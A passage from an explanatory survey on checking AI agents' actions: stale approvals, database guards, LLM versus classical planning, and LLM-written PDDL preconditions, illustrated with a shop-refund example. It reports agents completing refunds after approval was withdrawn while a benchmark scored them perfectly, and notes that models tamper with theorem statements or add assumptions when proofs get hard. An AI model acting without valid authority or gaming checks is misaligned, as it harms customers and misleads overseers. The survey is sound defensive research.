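Even a perfect record can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Ana may withdraw her approval after the gate has checked it, or another agent may refund the order first. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found a possible problem of this kind in 56 of 66 AgentDojo tasks. The criterion was broad, covering any task in which one call reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged, and most useful work meets it. In one test, combining two tools into one cut the average time between check and use from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds, which made the problem rarer but didn't eliminate it.

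*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the script the user had approved. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the program did.

Santos-Grueiro also withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while agents were working. Each model faced 36 such changes, under instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many tasks each of four models completed without valid authority:

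| Model | No notice of the change | Notice | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The model could not have detected some of the changes in the first column. The last column is more worrying because the information was available, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked it up after the change. Task scores can also hide the problem. In three τ-bench tasks, four of five models made the change in every run after losing the authority to do so, and the benchmark gave them full marks.

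Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change should check the authority in the same indivisible step. A single approval must also satisfy all the conditions. Suppose Ana approves a refund, the order changes, and she approves the new version but then withdraws that second approval. Her first approval is still active and her second is for the current version, so a service that checked separately for an active approval and for an approval of the current version would allow the refund, even though no valid approval covers it.

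### Which changes should block an action?

A database can check a condition and write the result in one step. In the first section, a customer had paid $54 and received $20 back, which left room for a further $34. The shop could record that refund like this:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 34
WHERE id = 'o1'
  AND status = 'delivered'
  AND refunded + 34 <= paid
```

If another agent has refunded $10 in the meantime, the last condition is false and the database changes nothing. The shop should send the money only if this step succeeds.

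Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared this kind of guard with two simpler ones. An epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A version guard blocks it if the record in question has changed. A predicate guard, like the code above, blocks it only if a stated condition has become false. For a refund, they would behave like this:

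| Change since the agent looked | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent refunds the order | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| The warehouse adds a note to the order | blocks | blocks | allows |
| The system writes an unrelated log entry | blocks | allows | allows |

The researchers tested 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. They paired changes that made an action unsafe with similar changes that did not, and timed each change to fall between the check and the write. None of the three guards (epoch, version and predicate) let an unsafe write through in 3,520 scripted trials each. Checking first and writing in a separate step led to an unsafe write in 45.5% of trials. In the 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the epoch guard blocked every action, the version guard blocked 80% and the predicate guard blocked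 none.

These percentages reflect the mix of cases the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often each outcome would occur in practice. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe with a check immediately before the write, compared with 66% without any check in one busy setting. A late check therefore prevents most accidents, but the remaining gap matters more when an attacker can choose the timing of a change.

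The version guard's reliability also depends on where the version number comes from. Across 3,456 proposals from three small open models, a guard that used the number in the model's own proposal allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. When the surrounding program stored the number instead, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

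The predicate guard checks only the conditions its author thought of, so it can miss hazards those conditions don't cover. Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, such as an expired approval, and the predicate guard missed all of them. The epoch and version guards caught three, because they respond to any change in the record. For large refunds, a shop might reasonably prefer the version guard and accept more needless refusals.

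All three guards missed the other two hazards, which involved data stored elsewhere in the database. In one, a program started using a file just as the agent deleted it. Adding a condition about other users of the file worked only if the new use was already recorded when the deletion began. Making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything was meant to cover overlapping operations, and it reduced unsafe deletions from 100 in 100 trials to none.

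The information in a refusal affects what the agent does next. In tests on four small models, actions that had become unsafe were blocked. When the models were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried the same action again in 48.2% of cases. When the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, they did so in 1.6%.

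## Do explicit action models still help now that language models plan well?

The gates in the last two sections check one call at a time. An action model also lists each action's effects, so a program can work out before anything runs whether a whole sequence of calls would succeed. Language models were bad at this kind of lookahead until about 2024, so researchers paired them with planners. The best models now solve about as many standard planning problems as the best planners do, which removes the original reason for the pairing. An action model still lets a program check a plan, but how useful that is depends on the task.

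### Two ways to join a model to a planner

In translate-and-solve, the language model only translates, and a classical planner does the planning. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a person wrote the PDDL domain file, which defines the actions, and one example of a problem translated into PDDL. GPT-4 then translated each new problem from ordinary language into a PDDL file containing the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner found a plan, and GPT-4 translated it back into ordinary language.

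The tests included 20 tasks in Blocksworld, a standard domain in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 found valid plans for 30% of them by itself and for 90% with the planner. When planning alone, it once put block b3 on b5 and then tried to put b2 on b5 as well. Without the example translation, GPT-4 invented a predicate and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table, and the combined system solved no tasks in any of seven domains.

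The planner's answer is correct only for the file the model writes. If Ana wants a refund for her shoes but the model names her jacket in the goal, the planner returns a correct plan for refunding the jacket.

In generate-and-test, the language model proposes a plan and other programs check it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call their version LLM-Modulo and the checking programs critics. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. The surrounding program sends any criticism back to the model for another attempt, and outputs a plan only once every hard critic has accepted it.

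For PDDL problems, the usual hard critic is a validator called VAL. It goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each precondition, and then checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

### A refund plan in the loop

This example starts in state s₀ from the first section, where the agent has identified Ana but not Ben. Ben paid for order o2 by PayPal, and g1 is Ana's gift card. The example adds an action identify(c) to the domain file, with no precondition and the effect identified(c). The goal is that someone has refunded o2 by some method.

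| Attempt | Plan the model proposes | Validator's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(ben, o2, g1) | Rejected at step 1: identified(ben) is false |
| 2 | identify(ben), refund(ben, o2, g1) | Rejected at step 2: g1 is neither the original payment method nor Ben's gift card |
| 3 | identify(ben), refund(ben, o2, paypal) | Accepted |

In the third attempt, the first action adds identified(ben) to the state. All the preconditions of the second action now hold, and its effects include refunded(o2, paypal), which satisfies the goal.

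Kambhampati and colleagues allow a critic to return only "try again", one fault, or all the faults. The critic in the table returns one fault at a time. If it had returned both faults after the first attempt, the model could have produced the correct plan on the second.

The loop is sound if its hard critics are sound, meaning that every plan it releases is valid. Whether it is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, depends on the language model, because the critics can only reject plans. A classical planner can be complete in principle but still run out of time before it finds a plan.

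A language model can also guide a planner's search. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), models wrote heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal, and a planner used them to decide where to search first. With Claude Opus 4.6's heuristics, the planner solved 148 of 180 problems. A poor heuristic can slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every precondition.

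### How models planned before 2025

In 2022, *Solving PDDL Planning Problems with Pretrained Large Language Models* reported mixed results over 18 domains, with a few clear successes, and confirmed an earlier finding that language models failed in Blocksworld. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. GPT-4 solved about a third of their small Blocksworld problems, but only one in 600 when misleading names replaced the usual ones. Renaming doesn't affect a planner, so they concluded that the models were recalling similar plans from their training data.

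Feedback from VAL raised performance in Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds. With misleading names, performance reached only about 10%, because even a perfect critic helps little if the model hardly ever proposes a valid plan. In one test on colouring graphs, having GPT-4 criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones.

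OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, planned better than earlier models but still failed on many problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, but 37.3% when random strings replaced the names in the same problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete but impossible plan for 54.

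They then put o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier:

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a verifier | Cost alone | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |

The figures don't separate the benefit of the feedback from the benefit of having up to ten attempts. The extra attempts are useful only because the verifier shows which one to keep. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small problems on a personal computer in an average of 0.12 seconds each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

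### Where models stand now

The most careful comparison since then is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), revised in 2026 to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 360 tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, newly generated so that no model could have seen the answers. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest of these planners, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

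| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
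| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 had solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains, since without Childsnack the planner would be ahead by ten. The models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack's sandwich-making, and the planner is far ahead in Rovers. Using whichever of the two was better in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, so they complement each other.

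Scrambling the names reduced the number of tasks GPT-5 solved by a quarter, to 152, but Gemini solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the scrambling, such as Sokoban from its grid and boxes. It solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, where it should have done much worse if memory explained its success. Some other models depend more on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that one model's success rate in Blocksworld fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when they renamed every predicate.

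Published results on later models come from other tests. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while Fast Downward solved 13 and 7 within its 300-second limit. The researchers chose problems that classical planners find hard, so the results show that GPT-5.2 can outperform Fast Downward on some problems but provide little evidence about the average one. GPT-6 Astra did less well on the spatial puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), which don't use PDDL. It averaged 82% on the easy planning puzzles, where people scored 99.9%, and 50% across all levels.

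### Why a guarantee still needs a check

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models can't plan and that any guarantee has to come from a sound check outside the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans for 245 of the 360 new tasks refute the first claim, but better planning doesn't affect the second. The model failed to produce a valid plan for the other 115 tasks, and VAL was needed to identify them. A system that released only plans VAL had accepted would have released the 245 valid plans and no invalid ones. Even if a future model solved 359 of the tasks, the check would still be the only way to find the one invalid plan before it ran.

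Proving a planning program correct once can replace checking each plan it produces. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write programs meant to solve every problem in a domain, along with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. For 12 of 13 domains, Lean accepted a proof, covering infinitely many problems, that the program always returns a valid plan that reaches the goal. For the thirteenth, Transport, the program solved every test task but the model couldn't complete the proof.

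This is still an outside check, and the researchers had to protect it by rejecting any code that changed the theorem's meaning or added assumptions, which models are known to do when a proof is difficult. People also supplied part of the input, including the conditions that define a legitimate problem and some of the invariants.

All these methods certify only that a plan works in the model of the world. The validator accepted identify(ben) because, in the domain file, identification always succeeds. In the real shop, Ben may mistype his email address, and the lookup then returns nothing. The file might also list o2 as delivered when the parcel is lost. VAL would accept the plan in both cases, and a Lean proof would not catch the error either. A language model that plans without a formal file may even account for failed lookups, since its training data describes many, but there is no guarantee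 that it will.

### What classical planners still offer

A classical planner can prove that no shorter plan exists. A* search does this with a heuristic that never overestimates the number of steps left to the goal. When A* selects a goal state for expansion, every unexplored alternative has an estimated total length at least as great, so none can be shorter.

Language models can find shortest plans without proving them shortest. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems, built so that a formula shows which plans are optimal. The model found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to retrieve, while A* solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. The researchers describe the model as matching the optimum with "near-perfect precision", but this is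 hard to reconcile with their own counts for that series, where it solved about 58% of problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. When two of the required blocks shared a tower, which made the order of moves matter more, the share solved with a shortest plan fell to 10%.

Some planners can also prove that a goal is unreachable. Stein and colleagues cite work on planners that output a certificate of unsolvability, which a separate program can verify. The shop could use this as a security test. Suppose it writes an action model of what its tools will accept, leaving out its policies, and gives a planner an attacker's goal of getting Ben's order refunded while nobody has identified Ben. If the refund tool doesn't check identification, the planner will find a one-step plan. If a complete planner exhausts the search and finds no plan, no sequence of calls in the model achieves the attack.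 A language model's failure to find an attack would be much weaker evidence.

The third advantage is cost. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core, while language models need clusters of specialised chips. An organisation with many similar problems can pay a language model once to write a planning program, then reuse the program. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote and repeatedly improved planning programs in Python, using a validator to test their plans. Creating a program cost $1.82 per domain on average, and the finished programs took 0.49 seconds per task. Their plans were nearly as short as those of leading planners.

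Translate-and-solve has lost much of its appeal as a way to raise success rates. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), direct planning with DeepSeek v4 Flash beat every translation method tested except PDDLCoder itself, although the ranking varied with the language model. However, direct planning produces no formal model that a planner or validator can reuse.

### Acting on results as they arrive

A classical planning problem gives the planner every relevant fact at the start, but a refund agent starts with almost none and has to find out who the customer is, which order they mean and whether it has arrived. Each answer can make the rest of a plan useless, and the customer may also change their mind. A planner could replan after every result, but a refund takes only a few calls, so finding the right sequence is rarely hard. For such an agent, most of the value of an action model lies in its preconditions,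 which a gate can check before each call.

Kambhampati and colleagues warned that enthusiasts for agents confuse acting with planning, because the ability to call a tool doesn't ensure that a series of calls will reach a goal. They are right that success isn't guaranteed, but an agent that sees the result of each call can often recover, unless an earlier action has made the task impossible to finish. For example, Agent-C's refusal led one model to look up the customer first.

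Suppose Ana asks for a refund on the shoes in order o1 and an exchange for the jacket in the same order. Both actions require delivered(o1) and delete it. A gate allows the refund, because its precondition holds, and then refuses the exchange. A validator that receives both steps in advance finds that the second would fail and rejects the plan before any money has moved. A complete planner can also establish that neither sequence works, so the agent can ask Ana which request matters more.

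Smaller models are weak at this sort of foresight. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models with at most 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of question about planning problems. Larger models that reasoned for longer were better at judging whether an action was applicable and what it would change, but they improved much less at working out which states were still reachable. This may not hold for the largest models, which the study didn't include.

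For most tool-using agents, a sensible compromise is to act step by step and validate the remaining plan only before an action that can't be undone. This requires the shop to describe effects as well as preconditions, and to keep both consistent with its tools. *TESS* (2026) identifies the same drawback in classical planners, whose guarantees depend on specifications written by experts.

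## Can a language model write correct preconditions for an action model?

For most of planning's history, people wrote action models by hand, which required knowledge of both PDDL and the domain. Language models can now draft PDDL domain files from descriptions in ordinary language, and in well-known planning domains they recover nearly all the preconditions. The remaining mistakes matter because any error in the file carries over to the planner or validator that uses it.

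### Three mistakes in the refund action

The refund action from the first section has four preconditions: identification, ownership, delivery and an allowed payment method. Each row below shows one change to the action's PDDL file.

| Mistake in the file | What a planner concludes | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition "delivered" is missing | Ben can get a refund for an order that is still in transit | The tool returns an error, or pays for a parcel that then arrives |
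| The payment methods are joined by `and` instead of `or` | Ben can't get a refund, because he has no gift card | A refund to his PayPal account would have worked |
| The effect that deletes "delivered" is missing | Ana can get one refund to her Visa card and another to her gift card | The tool refuses the second refund, or Ana gets paid twice |

The missing precondition makes the file too permissive, and VAL would accept the resulting plan. The `and` adds an unnecessary precondition, which makes the file too strict, so a solvable task looks unsolvable. The missing effect is another permissive mistake, because it leaves a precondition true after it should have become false. In a gate, customers will probably complain about a strict mistake because it blocks actions that should be allowed, but a permissive mistake can go unnoticed until somebody benefits from it.

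### Why a file can score well and still be wrong

Researchers score a generated action model on whether the file parses, whether a planner finds a plan with it, whether it matches a reference file written by an expert, and whether it behaves like the reference.

All three faulty files above parse. The two permissive ones also let a planner solve every task that the correct file can solve, because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. A refund action with no preconditions would therefore get a perfect score on a test that only checks whether a planner can find plans.

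Evaluations that compare generated preconditions with a reference usually report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated conditions that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference conditions that the model generated). If the refund action has three of its four preconditions and lacks "delivered", precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. If it has all four plus a harmless redundant one, such as requiring that the order's owner has an account, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. The scores are almost the same, but only the version without "delivered" lets the shop refund parcels in transit.

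*Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares how the generated and original domain files behave. The study generated up to 100 short plans per problem from each file and checked whether they were valid in the other. If a plan from the generated file fails in the original, the generated file is probably missing a precondition. If a plan from the original fails in the generated file, the generated file probably has an unnecessary precondition.

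The best model tested, LLaMA-2-70b, wrote an action that fitted the domain 94% of the time, but only 25% of its actions passed the test in both directions, even with every other action in the file already correct. The test can also miss mistakes because it used only two problems per domain. For example, if every order in the test problems has been delivered and no plan refunds an order twice, a file without the delivery condition will pass.

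### Results up to 2025

GPT-4 was the first model to write fairly good action models. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 41 actions one at a time, then repeat the process with the full list of predicates. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, of which some were trivial and only three were syntax errors.

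Six of the errors were in the 19 actions from two established planning domains. The other 53 were in 22 actions for a household robot, a domain the researchers had set up themselves. GPT-4 may have seen versions of the established domains in training, so the household result is probably a better guide to how well it would handle a shop's private tools. In one case, GPT-4 wrote an action for picking up an object without requiring that nothing was stacked on top of it, although it already had predicates for stacking.

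*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 101 domains. The models received the predicates and a short description of each action, such as "allows the robot to move from place to place", and had to infer the preconditions and effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a precondition F1 of 57.6 out of 100. With up to three rounds of parser error messages, the share of its files that parsed rose from 72% to 89%, but F1 rose only to 65.0.

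Files that don't parse appear to count as zero in these averages. If so, the files that parsed immediately scored about 80, and those fixed using the error messages scored about 44. Correcting a file's syntax evidently does little to improve its content.

Hu and colleagues also examined 101 files that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after seeing two examples. Of these, 24 were correct, 12 had syntax errors and 65 had errors of meaning. They counted 91 differences in meaning or wording, including 27 missing or incorrect preconditions and 10 unnecessary ones. Nine of the 91 expressed the same thing in a different way, but a comparison with a reference file can still penalise them.

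Some of the low scores reflect information missing from the descriptions. When the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects explicitly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's zero-shot precondition F1, measured after syntax corrections, rose from 44.0 to 65.0. The model still made many mistakes, even though the task had become one of translation.

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 160 descriptions of single actions. Most models wrote actions that parsed and fitted the domain, but noticeably fewer of the actions were equivalent to the originals. The LLaMA models failed because they wrote `:preconditions` where PDDL requires `:precondition`.

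The models also wrote problem files like the ones GPT-4 wrote in LLM+P. GPT-4o-mini wrote the highest share of files that parsed but was among the worst at writing equivalent ones, so a team that chose a model by how often its files parse could easily choose badly. The best model for equivalence, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote equivalent files for about 32% of the 13,203 problems.

### Executing the plans

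*PDDLCoder* uses a better test. The system writes the domain and problem files from a description that omits predicates, preconditions and effects. A planner then finds a plan, and a simulator executes it under its own rules, which the system never sees. A plan that exploits a missing precondition therefore fails at the step where the simulator enforces it.

PDDLCoder is itself an agent. It can edit the files, check their syntax, run a planner and request a review of the plan, in whatever order it chooses. The reviewer is a language model that sees the task description and the plan but not the PDDL, which prevents it from simply accepting the file's assumptions. The table shows the results on 106 problems in four domains:

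| Version | No valid file | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, no plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |

The three versions would have scored 98%, 95% and 91% if the researchers had counted only whether a planner found a plan, but the shares of plans that worked were 90%, 69% and 61%. A few of the failures may not come from errors in the file, because another language model converts each plan to the simulator's format, and about 2% of correct plans failed after this conversion. The researchers also ran each version only once.

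The reviewer helped most in a domain the researchers had invented, where a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs. The generated files often let the robot take a ring from underneath another, a mistake much like GPT-4's with stacked objects. With the reviewer, the number of problems solved rose from 12 to 28 out of 30. In the Tower of Hanoi domain, it fell from 17 to 15 out of 20, which could be chance.

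Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, report even higher numbers for LLM-DMGR, which extracts relations such as "robot at room" from the description, adds dictionary information about the verbs, and checks each action before planners test the complete file. Across ten established domains, planners found plans for 95% of problems when the system used DeepSeek-v4-flash to write the files and 93% when it used GPT-5-mini. When the models wrote each file in a single pass, the figures were 53% and 71%.

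These percentages measure whether a planner can find a plan using the generated file, so permissive mistakes don't lower them. LLM-DMGR also stops revising as soon as one planner solves one sample problem, and a missing precondition makes that easier. Liu and colleagues measure missing conditions separately. Files generated with DeepSeek contained 98% of the reference preconditions, and those generated with GPT-5-mini contained 99%. These figures measure only recall, so superfluous preconditions don't lower them.

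If a model included each precondition 98% of the time and omissions were independent, it would write a complete file for a shop with ten tools and four preconditions each only 45% of the time. The test was also easier than writing a file for a real shop, because the researchers produced the descriptions by translating the reference files into ordinary language. The descriptions were therefore likely to fit the files well, whereas a real shop's documentation may omit the rule that the refund tool rejects undelivered orders.

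None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which would probably make fewer translation mistakes. A better model can also fill in more of what a description leaves out, but it can't reliably supply an unusual rule that nobody has written down.

### What each kind of feedback can reveal

All of the recent systems revise their first drafts, and the source of the feedback largely determines which mistakes they find:

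| Feedback | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Parser errors | Misspelled keywords, undefined names, wrong number of arguments | Any mistake in a well-formed file |
| Planner finds no plan | Superfluous preconditions and missing effects that make a task unsolvable | Missing preconditions |
| An action fails when executed | Missing preconditions that the environment enforces, and some wrong effects | Superfluous preconditions, and rules that nothing in the environment enforces |
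| Records of successful actions | Superfluous preconditions | Missing preconditions |
| Human review | Any mistake the reviewer notices | Conditions the reviewer doesn't think of |

Planner errors can lead a model to the wrong repair. If an `and` makes Ben's refund unsolvable, correcting the `and` solves the task, but so does deleting the whole condition on payment methods.

Execution provides the missing evidence about preconditions. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, built a system that learns an action model by trying things out in simulated homes, two games and a robot's block-stacking task. It works roughly like this:

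1. A language model proposes a plan, and the system executes it until an action fails.
2. The model considers whether the system had the wrong facts about the starting state. If so, it corrects them and tries again.
3. Otherwise, the model guesses which precondition was false and proposes new preconditions and effects for the actions.
4. The system gives each proposed condition a probability. A new condition normally starts at 1. In each later round the probability is multiplied by 0.8, and the system adds 0.2 if the model proposes the condition again.
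5. The system draws an action model at random from these probabilities and asks a planner for a plan. If there is no plan, or the plan fails, it starts another round.

If the model proposes a condition once and then leaves it out for three rounds, the condition's probability falls to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so a single bad guess gradually loses influence.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote action models in one attempt for ALFRED, a simulated household. The action models had F1 scores of 71 and 76, but planning with them completed none of the tasks. Claude 3.7 completed 37% when it planned directly, so it did better without its action model. PSALM-V's action models had an F1 score of 91, and planning with them completed 74% of the tasks.

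This took 158 executed actions in ALFRED. Without the step in which the model guesses why an action failed, it took more than 1,000, and F1 fell to 64. A refund tool that returns "order not delivered" already provides that explanation, so a shop might need to observe far fewer failures.

Failed executions can't reveal an unnecessary precondition, because a planner never tries an action that the file forbids. If the file requires a gift card for refunds, the agent never attempts a PayPal refund, even though it would work. If a human employee has made such a refund, the shop could use its records to discover the error.

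Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested repair from both kinds of record. They used 12 domains to which earlier researchers had added random errors. Each came with plans that must work and plans that must fail at a particular step. A symbolic algorithm found the smallest set of edits that satisfied every such test, while language models proposed edits directly:

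| Method | F1 against the true repairs | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algorithm | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic algorithm passes every test by design but doesn't use the meaning of names. Suppose the only record is a refused PayPal refund for an order in transit. A precondition requiring delivery would explain the refusal, but so would one requiring a gift card, so the algorithm may choose either. A language model can infer from the names that delivery is the more likely condition, but its repairs don't reliably pass the tests. In one domain, GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 6% of the tests. It would make sense to use a language model to propose repairs and the tests to filter out any that fail, although the study didn't try this combination.

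Reviewers don't need to read PDDL. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 translate its PDDL files into ordinary language and revise the files in response to comments such as "there is a missing effect". Correcting all 56 factual errors took 59 comments. With the corrected files, a planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks. But these reviewers were experts looking for errors, and a busy shop manager may not notice that a plausible list of conditions is missing one.

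Replacing the human reviewer with a language model has had mixed results. In Text2World, a model that looked for errors in generated files was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. PDDLCoder's reviewer did much better, perhaps because it used a newer model and because a mistake is easier to recognise in a plan, such as one that pulls a ring from under another, than in the file that permits the move.

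### The qualification problem

Even a perfect reviewer couldn't list every precondition of an action. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and in *Circumscription* (1980) he illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can keep adding such conditions. Similarly, a refund can fail because the customer's card has expired, the bank has closed the account or the payment provider is offline.

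McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning that assumes an action will work unless the known facts imply an obstacle. A new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can then overturn the conclusion. Ordinary PDDL does not support this kind of reasoning.

Some planning systems add preconditions only when they become relevant. Tantakoun and colleagues describe two, COWP and LASP, in which a language model suggests additional preconditions after an unforeseen situation or a possible error. Because the model draws on general knowledge, nobody has to list every obstacle in advance, but this helps only if the system detects that something is unusual.

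Learning from execution has a similar limit. If an obstacle affects one refund in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 refunds. The shop would need to process about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A system that learns from execution therefore learns about common obstacles fairly quickly but rare ones slowly, and it has to fail at least once to learn about each.

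This is acceptable for an expired card. The payment provider declines the refund, no money moves, and the agent can ask for another refund method. The shop may not need a new precondition, because handling the error is enough.

It is much less acceptable when the tool carries out an action it should have refused. If the refund tool doesn't check who is asking, a refund to a stranger returns the same success message as any other. PSALM-V would have no failure to learn from, and the shop might hear about the mistake only when the real customer complains. The shop therefore has to supply the conditions that exist only in its policy, since execution can reveal only those the tool enforces.

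A test copy of the shop is a good place to discover what the tools reject, because failures there do little harm and a developer can reset it after each attempt, as researchers do with simulators. But the copy contains only the obstacles its builders included, so testing there can't uncover the ones nobody thought of.

McCarthy assumes that nothing is wrong unless there is evidence that something is, which suits actions that are harmless when they fail. For a large refund, the opposite default is safer. If the agent encounters a fact that the action model doesn't cover, such as a note that the customer's account is under investigation, it should pass the case to a person. This will delay some legitimate refunds, and it works only if the agent recognises that the note matters.

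## Which goals and rules resist being written as preconditions?

Somebody could have written down the preconditions missing from the action models in the last section. Other conditions are already in the policy, but their wording doesn't settle what would satisfy them. A programmer can quickly turn "refund only delivered orders" into code, but can't do the same with "be generous to loyal customers" until the shop decides who is loyal and how much it will spend on them.

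### How many rules can a program enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, and sorted them by the rules they state:

| What the benchmark states | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 49 (61%) | The agent should refuse to forge a passport, but has no instruction to put safety first |
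| Goals only | 19 (24%) | Refuse anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 (6%) | Don't help with a booking if the customer has already flown part of it |
| Verifiable rules for one task | 2 (3%) | Ask permission before clicking "Create group" |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | |

The top two rows make up the 85% of benchmarks without a concrete policy. Their designers rely on common sense but disagree about what it is. In one benchmark, an agent must always ask before sharing private information, while in another it should share without asking when the social setting is suitable. Hong and colleagues tried to write rules for some of these benchmarks afterwards and gave up. In CRMArena-Pro, a test for sales agents, a question about whether a potential customer is "qualified" counts as a breach of privacy in one task, but the agent is supposed to answer almost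 the same question in another.

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent involve a narrow job, such as serving airline customers. The researchers examined the airline policy from τ²-bench, the in-car assistant policy from CAR-bench, and 88 rules they had language models write for MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with medical records. They set aside sentences that impose no duty on the agent, then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the rest. Code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules, or 74% overall. For the airline and car policies, which no model wrote, the figure is 86%.

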